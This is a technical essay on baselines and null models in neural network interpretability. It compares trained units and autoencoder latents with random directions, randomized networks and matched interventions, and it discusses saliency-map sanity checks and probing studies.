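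A random direction should be hard to explain because its activation adds up small contributions from many features, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. A unit for one rare feature should instead stay near zero most of the time and occasionally be very active. Cunningham and colleagues found that latents whose activations were more skewed towards high values tended to score higher, though the correlation was weak, at about 0.2.

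An earlier report on the same project, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, shows that the scoring procedure can hide a difference between latents and single coordinates. In the residual stream of layer 2, latents scored no higher than single coordinates when half the test fragments were the unit's top-activating ones and half were random. When each half was scored separately, the latents scored higher on both.

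The reversal is possible because some coordinates stay highly active throughout a passage, such as one full of numbers. Suppose a coordinate's activation alternates between 8 and 10 in the top fragments and between 0 and 2 in the random ones. An explanation that predicts 10 for every token in the top fragments and 0 for all others has a correlation of 0.97 with the actual activations, but it predicts none of the variation within a fragment.

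Latents also have an advantage unrelated to their direction. Each has a learned threshold below which its activation is zero, which removes much of the noise. The report tested whether this threshold explained the latents' success by giving random directions a similar one. The random directions' scores on the mixed fragments did not noticeably improve.

When OpenAI introduced automated scoring, it also looked beyond single neurons. It started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it and predict its activations, and then adjusted the direction to agree better with those predictions. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that after several rounds, the average score in layer 10 was 0.718, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. This shows that a layer can contain directions that are much easier to explain than its neurons, but not that arbitrary directions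 are easy to explain, because the adjusted directions are no longer random. The high score also comes from directly optimizing the score, so the right null model would run the same optimization on shuffled activations.

Random directions are a weak baseline when better alternatives are easy to compute. *ICA Lens* (2026) reports that ICA directions were highly competitive with autoencoder latents when a classifier had to recognize a concept from only a few units, and that they consistently did better than PCA. A researcher who claims that an autoencoder is needed to find a unit should therefore also compare it with ICA.

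### Neurons in dense and sparse networks

Ordinary neurons have scored so low in recent tests that random directions could not score much lower. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories. Each layer of the sparse model has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight highest activations for each token. The dense models have no such limit. GPT-4o-mini explained 100 neurons from each model, then used each explanation to predict whether the neuron was active in each of 20 new excerpts.

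| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | – |
| Dense, 256 neurons per layer | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, predicts text as well as the sparse model | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, as wide as the sparse model | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The comparison with the equally wide dense model shows that the sparse model's lead doesn't come from having more neurons. But part of the lead may come from the test, because text that activates a neuron may be easier to tell apart from random text when the neuron is active on one token in a thousand than when it is active on half of them, whatever the neuron encodes. To check this, a researcher could take 8,192 random directions in the dense model, keep only the eight highest activations for each token, and score those directions the same way.

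### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a closely related test. They replaced parts of a sparse autoencoder with random numbers and measured how much its scores fell.

They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. These were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each input was a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents, about 20 of which could be active at once, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine of at least 0.8 with it. A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. The nearest of 3,200 random latents would have a cosine of only about 0.34 with a given feature.

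When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance in the inputs but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered three out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much rarer than others, as in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its inputs fairly well without finding the features that produced them.

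Real features are correlated, whereas these were independent. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the task harder, and TopK was also the best of the four on a separate benchmark with correlated features. The sparse language model allows a test on real text, because its neurons' output vectors are known. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained an autoencoder with the right number of latents and found the closest latent to each true vector. The cosine between the two averaged 0.465, compared with about 0.23 expected for random latents, so the autoencoder did better than random but was far from recovering the neurons.

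For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, and autoencoders with 73,728 latents. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder's directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder trains normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder's directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
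- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder train.

They used four measures. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the autoencoder explains. Interpretability is the accuracy with which a language model, given an explanation of a latent, sorts 100 excerpts into those that activate the latent and those that don't. Probing picks the latent that best separates texts with a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from texts without it, and measures how well that latent classifies them. Editing replaces some latents' values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", after which the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

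| Measure | Fully trained | Best baseline | Which baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | Frozen decoder, matched to the covariance |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | Soft-frozen decoder |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the measures, not a judgment of sparse autoencoders.

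### How random the frozen autoencoders are

No single baseline came close on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66 on probing, and the frozen decoder scored 0.55 on editing. The soft-frozen decoder, which is much less random than its name suggests, had the best results on everything except probing.

A direction $d$ that has a cosine of 0.8 with its random start $r$ can be written as

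$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is at right angles to $r$ and training is free to choose it. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.02 for 2,304 dimensions. A soft-frozen latent can therefore have a component along a learned direction about 30 times larger than chance would provide.

Korznikov and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue the opposite. They calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any random initial decoder direction. That is correct, so no decoder direction can closely match the feature. But a latent can carry information about a feature without closely matching it, and a component of 0.6 could be enough.

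They also tried stricter limits. The last row below is the frozen decoder with uniformly drawn directions:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest learned component | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

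The probing scores hardly depend on how far the directions are allowed to move, which supports Korznikov and colleagues' criticism of that measure. The editing score, however, stays high as long as the directions can move a little and drops when they can't move at all.

The drop is larger than it looks, because the editing score averages how well an edit changes the targeted fact and how well it leaves other facts unchanged. An edit that does nothing fails completely on the first and succeeds on the second, so it should score about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen autoencoder that explained none of the variance still scored 0.485. Measured from 0.5, the frozen decoder's 0.56 is about a quarter of the way to the fully trained score. The results from layer 19 of Gemma are uninformative for the same reason, since every version there scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

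Interpretability and probing scores depend only on the latents' activations, which the encoder computes. The encoder can still learn when the decoder is completely frozen, so a frozen decoder is a poor null model for the claim that a latent is active on a certain concept. The frozen encoder is much closer to a random-direction baseline, because each latent's activation depends on a random direction and a learned threshold. It scored 0.64 on both probing and editing, and roughly 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. These results are clearly worse than those of full training, but they make an interpretability score of 0.75 for a single latent weak evidence that training found a special direction.

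How the random directions were drawn also mattered here. Matching them to the covariance raised the variance explained by the frozen decoder from 0.43 to 0.57 but lowered that explained by the frozen encoder from 0.48 to 0.11. A researcher who tries only one method may get a baseline that is needlessly easy to beat.

"Match" is also too strong for some of the results. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 significance tests each for variance explained, probing and editing, across two models and with three training runs per version. The fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 tests on variance explained, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. With only three runs, the other tests could easily have missed a real difference. They did not test the interpretability scores for significance, since those come from a single run. The gaps on probing were still small, and a new autoencoder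 design should have to beat all three baselines before anyone treats its scores as evidence of learned features. Beating them would not show that the language model itself needs to be trained, because *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for randomized models.

### Shapes formed by random categories

Random baselines can also undermine claims about how several concepts are arranged. A 2024 study of the language model Gemma-2B reported two geometric patterns in the vectors the model uses to choose its next word. The direction for a broad category, such as "animal", was at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". Categories at the same level, such as mammals, birds and fish, formed the corners of regular-looking polytopes, which are shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra.

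Critics ran the same code on five invented categories, each a list of about 100 unrelated objects. The invented categories produced the same right angles and the same kind of shape. Real categories also produced both when the critics replaced the model's vectors with random ones.

Both patterns are to be expected in a space with 2,048 dimensions. Two random directions there typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so almost all pairs are nearly at right angles. The original analysis also rescaled the vectors in a way that pushes them further towards right angles. Any three points that aren't on a line form a triangle, and any four that aren't in a plane form a tetrahedron, so a handful of categories in thousands of dimensions will almost always form such a shape.

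The critics also raised a weaker objection, based on their finding that "joy" and "sadness" were at right angles, although opposites might be expected to point in opposite directions. The original researchers replied that some contexts make both words more likely, so they needn't be opposites in the model. They also shared new results with better shuffled controls. Categories might still have a distinctive geometry, but showing this would require a measurement that differs between real categories and invented ones of the same size.

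### What a tie shows

If a neuron scores the same as random directions, the network doesn't represent the concept along that neuron any more than along an arbitrary direction. The layer may still carry the concept, though. Rotating a layer of AlexNet removed most of its detectors but left the network's accuracy almost unchanged, because the rotation preserved all the information.

Random directions can carry some of this information. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* tested whether directions in a language model could separate examples by utility, roughly how good or bad a situation is. Random directions were right about 60% of the time in later layers, and a trained classifier about 83%. If activations varied equally in all directions, a random direction among thousands of dimensions would do barely better than 50%, so the 60% suggests that utility is related to some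 of the directions in which activations vary most. A neuron with 62% accuracy would beat chance but be unremarkable in such a layer.

By the same reasoning, lucky picks from a large set of units can't explain the frozen autoencoders' probing scores. On 1,000 inputs, the best of 73,728 on-off units unrelated to a balanced concept would classify it with an accuracy of only about 0.57. The frozen encoder's 0.64 is higher because its random directions pick up real information from the layer.

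Researchers can also interpret a tie more easily by checking how high both scores are. In the BERT study, neurons and random directions both scored around 80%, so the test was too easy to distinguish them. If both had scored close to chance, the more likely conclusion would be that neither kind of unit has a simple explanation.

Matching a concept better than random directions do supports the claim that a unit is special, but it doesn't establish what the unit encodes. If the pets in a set of pictures are usually indoors, a unit that encodes indoor scenes would also match "pet" better than most random directions.

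## Comparing the network with untrained and randomized copies

A neuron can match "pet" far better than random directions in its layer even if training contributed nothing to the match, because the architecture and the photographs might be enough to produce it. To check this, researchers repeat the analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. This null model has the same architecture and receives the same photographs, but it has learned nothing or has lost part of what it learned.

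The pet neuron has no counterpart in such a copy. If it is neuron 300, neuron 300 in the copy is an arbitrary unit with unrelated weights. The researcher therefore has to search all the units in the copy too, then compare the best "pet" unit in each network, or the number of units above the same threshold. Repeating this for many copies gives a p-value in the usual way.

### What each kind of randomization keeps

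Researchers randomize networks in several ways to answer different questions. In a language model, one decision is how to handle the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer.

| Randomization | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights from before training | Architecture and inputs | Everything learned, including the size of the weights |
| All weights redrawn at the trained scale | Also the average and spread of each trained weight matrix | Every learned pattern within the matrices |
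| The same, with the trained embeddings kept | Also what the model learned about each token on its own | What the later layers learned |
| One block redrawn | The trained weights everywhere else | What that block learned |
| Noise in place of token embeddings | All the other trained weights | Any link between a token and the activations |

The scale of the weights affects how activations grow from layer to layer. If trained weights are much larger than initial ones, a trained network may differ from its untrained copy for that reason alone. Randomly redrawing each weight matrix with the same mean and spread as the trained one removes this difference in scale.

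When noise replaces the embeddings, every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, so the vectors for "dog" in two different sentences are unrelated. This version mainly checks the scoring, because a method that still found units for "dog" would be finding them in noise.

In an ordinary image classifier, a neuron's activation depends only on the layers before it. Redrawing the weights in later layers leaves its activations unchanged, so a copy randomized only in those layers can't serve as a null model for what the neuron responds to.

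### Saliency maps from networks with random weights

The check became well known through a test of saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that mattered to a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that these maps should change when the network's weights do. They randomized the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 one block at a time, from the output back to the input, until all 17 blocks were random, and compared the new maps with the originals at each stage. In other experiments they randomized single layers, or trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could fit only by memorizing them.

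| Method | How it marks a pixel | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | By how much the output would change with the pixel | The map changed |
| GradCAM | By the activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients | The map changed |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | By a gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | The object stayed visible, but the signs became random |
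| Guided backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | By a gradient with negative values removed at each layer | The map hardly changed |

When a method multiplies gradients by the input, the object stays visible even if the gradients are random. For example, take four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where the last two belong to a handwritten digit. Random gradients of 0.3, −0.7, 0.5 and −0.4 give a map of 0, 0, 0.5 and −0.4. Another random draw might give 0, 0, −0.6 and 0.3. Both maps show where the digit is, although neither network has learned anything about digits. The maps' disagreement is visible only in the signs, so someone looking at brightness alone would miss it.

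Guided backpropagation produced maps much like those of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods like this can't help find errors in what a network has learned.

### Objections to the saliency test

Later researchers accepted that an explanation of a network should depend on its weights, but doubted that the test ranks methods fairly. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that guided backpropagation did poorly on this test but clearly beat several gradient methods on another. The other test blurs the regions a map marks as important and measures the effect on the output.

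One reason lies in how the test compares maps. A common measure, the structural similarity index, is computed for each patch of two maps $A$ and $B$ as

$$\frac{c_1 + 2ab}{c_1 + a^2 + b^2}\cdot\frac{c_2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{c_2 + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the averages of the two patches, var and cov are their variances and covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. For identical maps both factors are 1. For maps of pure noise the covariance is about zero, so the second factor nearly vanishes. Since the test rewards low similarity, a method that returned random noise would pass with an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may account for some of their success.

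The other reason is that randomizing from the output downwards leaves much of the network intact. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, whatever its weights. An accurate map should then leave the lake blank both before and after the later layers are randomized. In ResNet-34, connections that skip over a layer had a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomized the weights of a single layer, the 1,000 class outputs remained clearly correlated with their original values, so an accurate map should have changed little.

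The result also depends on the pictures used. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one could both reasonably highlight it. They built tasks in which the two should differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed by this standard, highlighting only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for the random one. However, this demonstration relies on judging example maps by eye, which the original test was meant to replace.

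*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes. One averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise, and the other avoids measuring how similar the maps are.

The objection about the choice of pictures also applies to neurons. If every test picture shows one pet in the centre of a plain background, a random unit that responds to anything in the centre will look like a pet unit. Pictures that show a pet beside another object could reveal a difference between the trained network and the random one.

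### Face units without training

Researchers have disagreed about whether an untrained network contains units for faces. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and showed it grey photographs from six categories: faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They matched the categories on brightness, contrast, size and position. They treated every position of every channel as a separate unit, which gave 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each other category, at P < 0.001 without a correction for the number of units.

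Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 units per network passed the test for face units, with a standard deviation of 63. Chance can't explain this many. A false-positive rate of 0.001 would give about 43, and even that overestimates what chance would produce, because the test counts differences in both directions and a face unit had to respond more strongly to faces than to each of the five other categories.

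The units also responded to faces that Baek and colleagues had not used to select them, including photographs from other laboratories and computer-generated faces. The effect sizes imply that a new face produced a stronger response than a non-face picture in at least 73% of pairs. The units responded less to texforms of faces, which keep the local texture but not the recognizable face. They also responded less to scrambled faces, but that result is partly circular because scrambled faces were among the categories used to select the units.

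A unit with random weights can respond selectively to faces without representing them in any rich sense. Suppose each picture has four patches. Faces always have two dark patches (0.2) above two bright ones (0.8), while the patches of other objects vary around 0.5. Each unit adds up the four patches with random weights of +1 or −1. One unit in 16 will have −1 for both upper patches and +1 for both lower ones. Its activation is 1.2 for every face, including new ones, and averages 0 for other objects. There would be no such unit for a category whose layout varies from picture to picture.

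The experiments fit this account. When Baek and colleagues tested the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they found selective units for only 39. One was the gazania, a flower with a simple round shape. Classes whose pictures clustered more tightly in the network's activations tended to have more selective units (correlation 0.585). Matching on brightness, contrast, size and position didn't remove this kind of shared layout.

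### Why a second study found no such units

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, came to the opposite conclusion. They report that none of 20 untrained networks met their criterion for units selective for faces, bodies and scenes. When they relaxed the threshold they did find selective units, but the preferences didn't consistently carry over to new pictures. Both studies took their pictures from the same public collection, so the disagreement comes from other choices:

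| Choice | Baek and colleagues | Dipani and Ratan Murty |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 100 AlexNets | 5 each of AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/32 |
| Other categories | Hands, horns, flowers, chairs, scrambled faces | Scenes, bodies, objects, written characters, scrambled pictures |
| Pictures per category | 200 | 288 (144 scrambled) |
| Threshold | P < 0.001 | t > 7, then t > 3 |
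| Smallest gap that passes, in standard deviations | About 0.34 | About 0.58, then 0.25 |
| New pictures | Faces only | Faces, scenes, bodies and objects |
| Layer | Last convolutional layer | The layer whose selective units best matched the brain region |

The row of smallest gaps follows from the thresholds and the numbers of pictures, and it resolves much of the contradiction. A unit whose responses to faces and chairs differ by 0.4 standard deviations would count as a face unit in the AlexNet study but fail the t > 7 threshold. The same network could therefore have 250 face units by one standard and none by the other.

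At t > 3, the criterion is looser than that of Baek and colleagues and admits units with a gap of only 0.25. These weaker units may account for some of the failures to generalize. The new pictures were also a harder test, because Dipani and Ratan Murty used a separate set in which the other categories were new too, whereas Baek and colleagues tested new faces against the same kinds of object as before. A unit that detects "dark above bright" might respond more to any set of faces than to horns and chairs, but fail the test once the comparison includes photographs of bodies or landscapes.

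The distribution of the random weights is a less likely cause. Baek and colleagues varied its spread from 5% to 200% of the standard value, and the number of face units barely changed.

It is unclear whether every untrained network lacked category-selective units at t > 7. The results section says that no untrained network met the criterion "across faces, bodies, and scenes", but the methods section says only that several networks had no units above the threshold. Some networks may have had units for one category but not for the others.

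Dipani and Ratan Murty conclude that training is essential for category selectivity. Their evidence supports this for strong selectivity that holds up on new pictures, which they found reliably in trained networks, but it doesn't rule out weaker preferences in untrained ones. The results of Baek and colleagues show that a lenient criterion reveals little about training. Networks they trained with faces as an extra class had fewer face units than untrained networks, but those units were more selective. After training on ordinary ImageNet, which has faces in some photographs but no face class, average selectivity was lower than without any training. Finding face units in an ordinary AlexNet by this criterion is therefore no reason to credit training for them.

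### Units for numbers and places

Untrained networks also contain units that seem to encode number. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, found units in a randomly initialized AlexNet that were most active for a particular number of dots. They traced this to earlier units whose activations rise or fall steadily as the number of dots increases. Adding rising and falling activations together can produce a peak at an intermediate number, and random weights sometimes combine them to do so.

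Place cells are neurons that fire when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, showed object-recognition networks the views from different positions in a virtual room. Like place cells, some units were active in only one area of the room, even in untrained networks. Views from neighbouring positions look alike, so a unit that responds to one view will usually respond to those next to it. When the researchers left out these place-like units, the remaining units still carried information about location. Dipani and Ratan Murty applied the same strict test to photographs of scenes as to faces, and reached the same negative result in untrained networks.

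### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison on autoencoder latents in language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (earlier titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*). They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for which the initial weights are also available. They trained autoencoders on several layers of each model in five versions: the trained model, the model with its initial weights, the model with all weights redrawn at the trained scale, the model with weights redrawn in the same way but the trained embeddings kept, and the trained model with noise in place of embeddings.

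For each autoencoder, a language model explained 100 randomly chosen latents and then judged whether marked tokens fit the explanations, which is called the fuzzing test. In the largest model tested, scores for the trained version overlapped with those for all three randomized versions, while the noise version stayed near chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of the randomized and trained versions with similar accuracy.

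The latents from noise scored poorly, so the test doesn't give high scores to everything, which makes the tie more informative. Their low scores are also some reassurance about the flaw Chen found in stored fuzzing runs, where counting the marks was enough to get a high score. If that shortcut had dominated here, the latents from noise should have scored well.

Randomized versions of Pythia-70m had relatively low scores, but the gap between randomized and trained models narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents in larger autoencoders are more specific and therefore easier to explain. The autoencoders' sizes are consistent with this. Each had 64 times as many latents as its layer had dimensions, or about 33,000 for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger autoencoders had enough latents to represent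 every token separately.

### How widely a latent's activation spreads over tokens

Many latents in the randomized models responded to single tokens. One latent in the largest model at initialization was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes. A latent in a randomized version was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Such latents get high scores because their activations are easy to explain and predict.

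Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top-activating examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, while one whose activation is spread evenly over eight different tokens has an entropy of 3.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers combine words into broader concepts. In the randomized models, entropy tended to be lower and did not show the same rise. Entropy therefore separated the trained models from the randomized ones, which the interpretability scores did not.

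The noise version's latents had consistently high entropy because they were active on many unrelated tokens, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of a good latent. Entropy is more useful when combined with the explanation score. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had explanations that predicted their activations well. In the randomized models, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its explanation did.

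A broad latent could still be responding to a list of related words, so it also needs the tests with paraphrases and matched vocabulary. Conversely, a unit that responds to a single word may still be useful to a trained model, so narrowness alone doesn't justify dismissing it. Heap and colleagues limit their conclusion to average scores and don't claim that autoencoders on trained models find nothing more than those on random ones.

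### Cases where training made a clear difference

Heap and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that found random models did much worse. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues reported that automated interpretability scores clearly separated a trained single-layer model from a random single-layer model. This is compatible with the Pythia results, where the gap was also larger in small models.

In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues compared autoencoders on chess models with trained and random weights, and those on the trained models recovered far more meaningful structure. Heap and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Many concepts in language are rare and have their own word, such as "serendipitous", so a latent that responds to the word seems to encode the concept. A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, has no word in the list of moves. To detect it, a model has to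 work out where the pieces are, which a model with random weights is unlikely to do.

### Probes on 100 randomized models

Probes allow a similar comparison for information spread over a whole layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes three experiments that each compared a trained model with 100 randomized ones.

The first used BERT and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. A linear probe on any layer predicted whether a review was positive much better than guessing. But no layer differed significantly from the same layer in the randomized models. The trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers, so a test with a larger sample might have detected a difference.

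For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, probes on 500 sentences again beat the baseline of always choosing the most common answer. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than randomized models, and by a much smaller margin. Randomized models do well because many words are nearly always the same part of speech. A probe that can identify "the" from the activations can label it correctly without any information about grammar.

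The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the language model Pythia-160m. This time the randomized models kept the trained embeddings, and only the blocks after them were random:

| Where the probe reads | Share of variance in location predicted ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Trained embeddings, before any block | About 0.45 |
| Last layer, after random blocks | About 0.38 |

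Almost half the variation in location was therefore available from the token lookup alone. Random blocks lost only a little of it. The trained blocks did better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random results.

The paper takes this as evidence that the model learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings contain. The comparison with random blocks can't establish that alone, because blocks that passed the embeddings on unchanged would stay at 0.45, well above 0.38. To show that the trained blocks add something, their $R^2$ must also exceed that of the embeddings. The model learned its embeddings from text, so the 0.45 is also a product of training, and a tie in this experiment would not have shown whether training as a whole produced the information.

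### Why a random network still contains information

Random weights mix the inputs together, but they mix them in the same way every time. Suppose a network receives (1, 0) for a dog and (0, 1) for a cat, and its two units have random weights:

| Unit | Weights | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, −1.1 | 0.6 | −1.1, set to 0 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A probe can easily distinguish the two animals using these activations. Unit 1 looks like a perfect dog detector, although it was never trained. The input already contained the distinction, and the network preserved it.

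The same reasoning applies to a sparse autoencoder. Suppose each input $x$ is a sum of a few features out of many, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero and each column of $D$ is one feature's direction. After a layer with random weights $W$, the activations are

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The activations are a sum of the same few features as the input, now along the directions in $WD$. An autoencoder that could find the features in the input may also find them in the activations.

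Real layers also set negative values to zero, so Heap and colleagues tested small random networks with this step on artificial data and on word vectors. The outputs were at least as easy to describe with a few active latents as the inputs. This was partly true even when the inputs were noise with no features, so a random network can also add some apparent structure. Heap and colleagues do not establish which effect matters more in the randomized Pythia models.

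Architecture contributes too. An image network applies the same filter at every position, so a random filter that responds to an edge in one corner also responds to it in the others. Adebayo and colleagues cite work in which randomly initialized networks trained on only a single picture could remove noise from it or fill in its missing parts.

When a trained network and a random one score equally well, the result doesn't support the claim that training created the feature. The units can still carry information about the concept. Baek and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of the face units in untrained AlexNets, and it detected faces nearly as well as one that used all 43,264 units. Even the units selective for hands, flowers and other objects were enough to detect faces. A trained network could likewise make good use of a unit that arose by chance from its random starting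 weights.

Two networks can also get the same score even when their units respond to different things, as the entropy of the Pythia latents showed. The comparison is more decisive when the concept can't be read directly from the input. If the concept is "pet", for example, a random model will have units that respond to "dog" and "cat" because each word is a token. A better test would use stories that never name the animal, in which somebody fills a water bowl, picks up a leash and opens the front door.

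## Testing claims that the network uses the neuron

The pet neuron could beat every baseline so far even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose it responds only to pets, and training produced this response, but all its outgoing weights are zero. The network would classify pets equally well without it. To find out whether the network uses a neuron, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation and measure the effect on the output.

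### Selective neurons and important neurons

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested whether selective neurons matter more than unselective ones in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They scored each unit's selectivity with CCMAS, the measure Gale and colleagues later criticized, then set the unit to zero and recorded how much the network's loss rose.

In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it was -0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers produced most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. But Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity only for output classes, and they left open whether the result holds for units that respond to other features, such as fur.

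Total accuracy or loss can also hide what a unit does. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing some units hurt particular classes, with more concentrated damage than removing random directions caused. For overall accuracy, units had only a small advantage over random directions. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, describe evidence that gains on other classes can offset a drop in performance on one class, and that the class with the drop isn't always the one that activates the unit most.

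According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), removing class-selective neurons does more damage early in training than later. Ablating neurons in a trained network therefore can't show whether the network needed selective neurons to learn. Leavitt and Morcos studied that question by training networks with a penalty on selectivity.

### Ablation, patching and steering

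Researchers mainly use three interventions:

- **Ablation** replaces a unit's activation with zero, with its average, or with its value on an unrelated input. It tests whether the output depends on the activation.
- **Activation patching** copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. It tests whether the activation carries information that changes the answer.
- **Steering** adds a multiple of a direction to a layer's activations. It tests whether that direction can push the output one way.

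If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are a layer's activations on two inputs and $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from A into B along $v$ gives

$$x_B' = x_B + (v\cdot x_A - v\cdot x_B)\,v$$

Only the part of the activation along $v$ changes. Steering gives $x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

The replacement value in an ablation can affect the result. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues, replacing a unit's activation with its average did more damage than replacing it with zero, possibly because a unit that is usually inactive rarely takes its average value.

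### Baselines for an intervention

Almost any large enough change to a network's activations will damage its output, so the baseline should be a change of similar size that is unrelated to the concept.

| Intervention | Baseline | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating a unit | Ablate random units with similar activation rates and sizes | Removing any unit this active does similar damage |
| Patching along a direction | Patch along random directions, changing the activation by the same length | Any change of that size alters the answer |
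| Steering | Add random directions of equal length | The same |
| Steering | Add differences between real activations | Any realistic change has this effect |
| Patching or steering | Use the direction for an unrelated concept | Any meaningful direction has this effect |

The measure of a neuron's size should take its outgoing weights into account. If the neuron being tested has an activation of 4 and its outgoing weights have a total length of 0.5, ablating it moves the layer's output by 2. Ablating another neuron with the same activation but outgoing weights of length 0.05 would move the output by only 0.2, which is far too weak a comparison.

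A matched random unit is active on as many pictures as the pet neuron, but it will still be inactive on most pictures of pets, and ablating it on those pictures changes nothing. Ablating the pet neuron could therefore have a larger effect simply because the neuron is active on the test pictures. To control for this, the researcher should also add a random vector to the layer's output on each picture, with the same length as the change that ablating the pet neuron causes there.

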